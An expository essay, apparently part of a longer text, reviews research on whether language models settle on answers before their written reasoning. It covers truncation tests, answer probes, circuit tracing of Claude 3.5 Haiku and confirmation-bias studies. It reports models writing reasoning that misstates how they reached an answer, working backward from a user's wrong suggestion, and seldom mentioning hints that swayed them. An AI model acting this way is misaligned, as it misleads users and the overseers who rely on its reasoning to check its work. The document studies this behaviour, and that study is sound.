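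When a left-to-right model reasons before answering, it always writes the answer last, so the order of its tokens can't reveal an early commitment the way a masked diffusion model's log can. Researchers have instead looked for early commitment by cutting short or altering the reasoning, predicting the answer from the model's internal state, and tracing the model's computation.

### Cutting short or altering the reasoning

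Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably made no difference to the answer.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

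The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text:

| Test | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
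| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning mattered most in algebra and hardly at all in easy science questions. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues varied difficulty directly by asking models of different sizes to add between 2 and 16 numbers. Reasoning changed the answer less often on easier sums and in larger models. A capable model may therefore depend less on its written steps than a weaker model does on the same problem.

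An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. Someone who can work out 3 × 4 + 5 in their head may still do it on paper, and would get 17 without the paper. Reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can also be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out.

A changed answer is ambiguous too, because a model may follow reasoning that it didn't need to reach its original answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four yes-or-no tasks. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the reasoning to reach their answers. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing it with incorrect reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers.

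### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer in the models' internal states at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning begins. They averaged the states for questions that a model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result is a direction, w, in the space of internal states. For a new question, the probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the model's internal state aligns with w. The table gives the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. AUC is the same ranking score used in the dementia study, and guessing would score 0.5.

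| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. We would expect this if Gemma worked out more of those answers while writing.

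On the anachronism questions, the probe must have detected more than whether an anachronism was present. Gemma got about 12% of these questions wrong, so a probe that detected only real anachronisms would have an AUC of about 0.88, assuming errors were equally common in both directions. The probe's AUC of 0.999 means it could also predict nearly all of Gemma's mistakes before Gemma had written any reasoning.

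To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to or subtracted it from the models' internal state during generation. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large change in a random direction. Sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new answer. One model, steered towards calling a false sports statement plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

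The researchers kept pushing while the models wrote the answer itself, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. They also had little success in changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tested. (Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering.)

Probes are harder to interpret once the model has started reasoning. Just before a model writes a candidate answer's name, its internal state must contain the information needed to write it, even if the model later rejects that candidate. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on internal states from just before a model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe predicted the name about to appear with 96.6% accuracy. The other predicted the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy, close to the 18.6% expected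 from guessing.

The result was different for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where a probe that used all the reasoning so far predicted the final answer better than it predicted the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all changed, so the cause is unclear. Mistaking the next candidate for the final answer should be less of a problem for Cox and colleagues, because their probe worked before the reasoning, when the model was not about to name an answer.

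### How early do reasoning models settle?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the text written by two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with a probe's predictions. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers used the probe to predict the final answer, made the model answer immediately, and asked another model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

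On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how much the rate of improvement differed between the probe and the model reading the text. A value near 0 means that both improved at about the same rate:

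| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Difficulty made a large difference for DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller one for GPT-OSS. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability from beginning to end. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction never changed.

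In another response, the probe's leading answer was at first one that would be right in an older version of Python. It switched at about the point where the response mentioned the difference between versions. Changes of mind in the text occurred in 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the others. The difference is real, but it supports a much weaker claim than the abstract's, which is that these changes occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts.

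*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models by cutting off their reasoning after every sentence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. On average, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset.

The choice of model mattered more than the dataset, which seems to conflict with the results of Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena and colleagues excluded responses to problems that the model could solve without reasoning. This removed most of the easy cases, where early commitment is most common, so the two studies may be compatible.

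They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing half of the numbers in the later reasoning altered more than a quarter of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling that reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. Their comparison of early and later reasoning is also uneven. They removed everything after the boundary when they changed the early numbers, but when they changed the later ones, they left the early reasoning intact for the model to rely on.

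### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Truncation and probes can suggest when an answer becomes available, but not how the model produces it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", components that are often active for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others, then checked the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

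In one experiment, the model Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of that line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku ended the line in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it ended the line in "green". The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

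In a sample of 25 poems, injecting features for a planned word into Haiku made it end the line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other models. But *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter test, in which the same internal representation must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models passed in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

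### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the second case, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied by 5 to get 4.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's answer by 5. The order on the page was therefore the reverse of the order in which the numbers depended on each other:

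| Step | On the page | In the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cosine is 0.8 | The user suggests 4 |
| 2 | Multiply 0.8 by 5 | Divide 4 by 5 |
| 3 | The answer is 4 | Write 0.8 as the cosine |

Haiku's written reasoning presents 0.8 as the premise and 4 as the conclusion, but the model arrived at 0.8 by working backward from 4. Although the causal mask prevents later tokens from influencing earlier ones, the 4 was already in the prompt, so Haiku could work toward it before writing any reasoning.

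Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that the suggestion was wrong. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at those. But when the problem involved the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

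An alteration test might mislead us here. If we changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well multiply by 5 and answer 3. We would correctly conclude that the written number influences the answer, but the text would still misstate where that number came from. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, the reasoning could be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

Circuit tracing also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their copy of the model is imperfect. The method doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's suggestion. The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would find.

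Anthropic has also tested whether models mention hints that influence them, such as "A Stanford professor says the answer is A". According to The Decoder, the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints more often than comparable models without reasoning training. But Cox and colleagues summarise the rate of disclosure as under 20%, so reasoning training did not solve the problem.

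### Confirmation bias in written reasoning

A model's initial belief about the answer might affect its reasoning much as a user's suggestion does. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) examined this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper estimated a model's initial belief from the probabilities it gave to each option without reasoning. A belief counted as strong when the entropy was low, with most of the probability on one option.

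The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused on one option and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the initial answer, and its quality had less influence on the final answer.

These correlations don't prove bias, because an easy question could produce both a confident first answer and a short explanation. A second experiment is more informative. Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning written by another, choosing cases where the reasoning supported a different answer from the reader's initial one. The table shows how often the reader followed the reasoning:

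| Test and reader | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA, OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA, Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Models resisted another model's contrary reasoning more when their initial belief was strong. That isn't always a mistake, since the strong belief may be right.

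Wan and colleagues found that low reliance on reasoning and unfaithfulness tended to occur on different questions, although researchers sometimes treat the first as a sign of the second. When models had strong beliefs, they usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so they relied little on the reasoning. Unfaithful answers, meaning those that didn't match what the reasoning supported, were more common when beliefs were weak.

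If a model answers that the street is wet whether or not it first writes "Rain wets streets", its answer doesn't depend on that sentence, even though the sentence supports it. Requiring the reasoning to agree with the answer is therefore a weaker standard than requiring it to describe accurately how the model computed the answer. The study covers only small models, multiple-choice questions and a single round of reasoning, so its results may not apply to reasoning models that revise their answers.

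### When the written steps have to matter

Early commitment can't explain why a model solves problems with written reasoning that it fails without it. On Han and colleagues' artificial puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8% right when it answered immediately, about the same as guessing, and 51.1% right with written reasoning. The process of writing must have supplied something the model lacked when it answered immediately.

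Experiments by Lanham and colleagues in 2023 suggest that the meaning of the reasoning steps contributed to their model's accuracy, not just the extra computation that comes with more tokens. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots kept the extra tokens but didn't improve accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly reduced accuracy, so the benefit didn't depend on a code hidden in the exact wording.

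*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also found that written steps make the remaining problem simpler. Without the steps in the context, probes could recover the answer only gradually across the model's layers. With them, probes could easily recover it at every layer.

Even when a model settles on an answer early, the rest of its reasoning may be a useful check on a good first guess. Suppose a model's first guess is right 90% of the time, and checking corrects half of its mistakes without introducing new ones. Checking changes only 5% of the answers, but it cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. In a truncation test, removing the check would leave the other 95% of answers unchanged.

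The checks in real models seem to be weaker than this. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located the first candidate answer in each of eight reasoning models' responses to mathematics problems. Over 90% of the later passages that led to another candidate confirmed the previous one. The tokens after the first candidate made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On harder problems the first candidate came later, so a larger share of the reasoning went into finding an answer.

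Training on long reflections may also help models get the first answer right. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that continued to the sixth candidate answer instead of stopping at the first. Average accuracy rose by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers rather than from self-correction.

Cox and colleagues add that a model with a well-founded first belief may do better to ignore a mistake in its own reasoning than to follow it. The answer would then be right even though the written steps don't lead to it.

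### What a reader can infer from an explanation

The position of an explanation settles little by itself, as the experiments that swapped reason and answer showed. For reasoning written first, the difficulty of the task and the results of any tests matter more:

| What the reader knows | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The question is easy for the model | The answer may have been available before the reasoning | Whether the reasons given are the ones that mattered |
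| The model fails without written steps | Some of the reasoning supplied needed information | Which steps did so |
| Cutting the reasoning short doesn't change the answer | The missing part was unnecessary this time | Whether it would have caught a mistake |
| Altering a step changes the answer | The model can use that step | Where the original step came from |
| A probe predicts the answer before the reasoning | The model already leaned towards it | Whether the reasoning could have changed it |

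"Easy" here means easy for the model, so a strong model may immediately answer a problem that a person finds hard. A reader can still check whether the steps in the reasoning are true and support the conclusion, whatever produced them.

Most readers can't examine a model's internal state, but they can run a simple version of the cosine experiment. If a prompt suggests an answer, they can ask the same question in new conversations, once with a different suggestion and once with none. If the intermediate steps change to reach whatever answer the prompt suggested, the model probably worked backwards from the suggestion.
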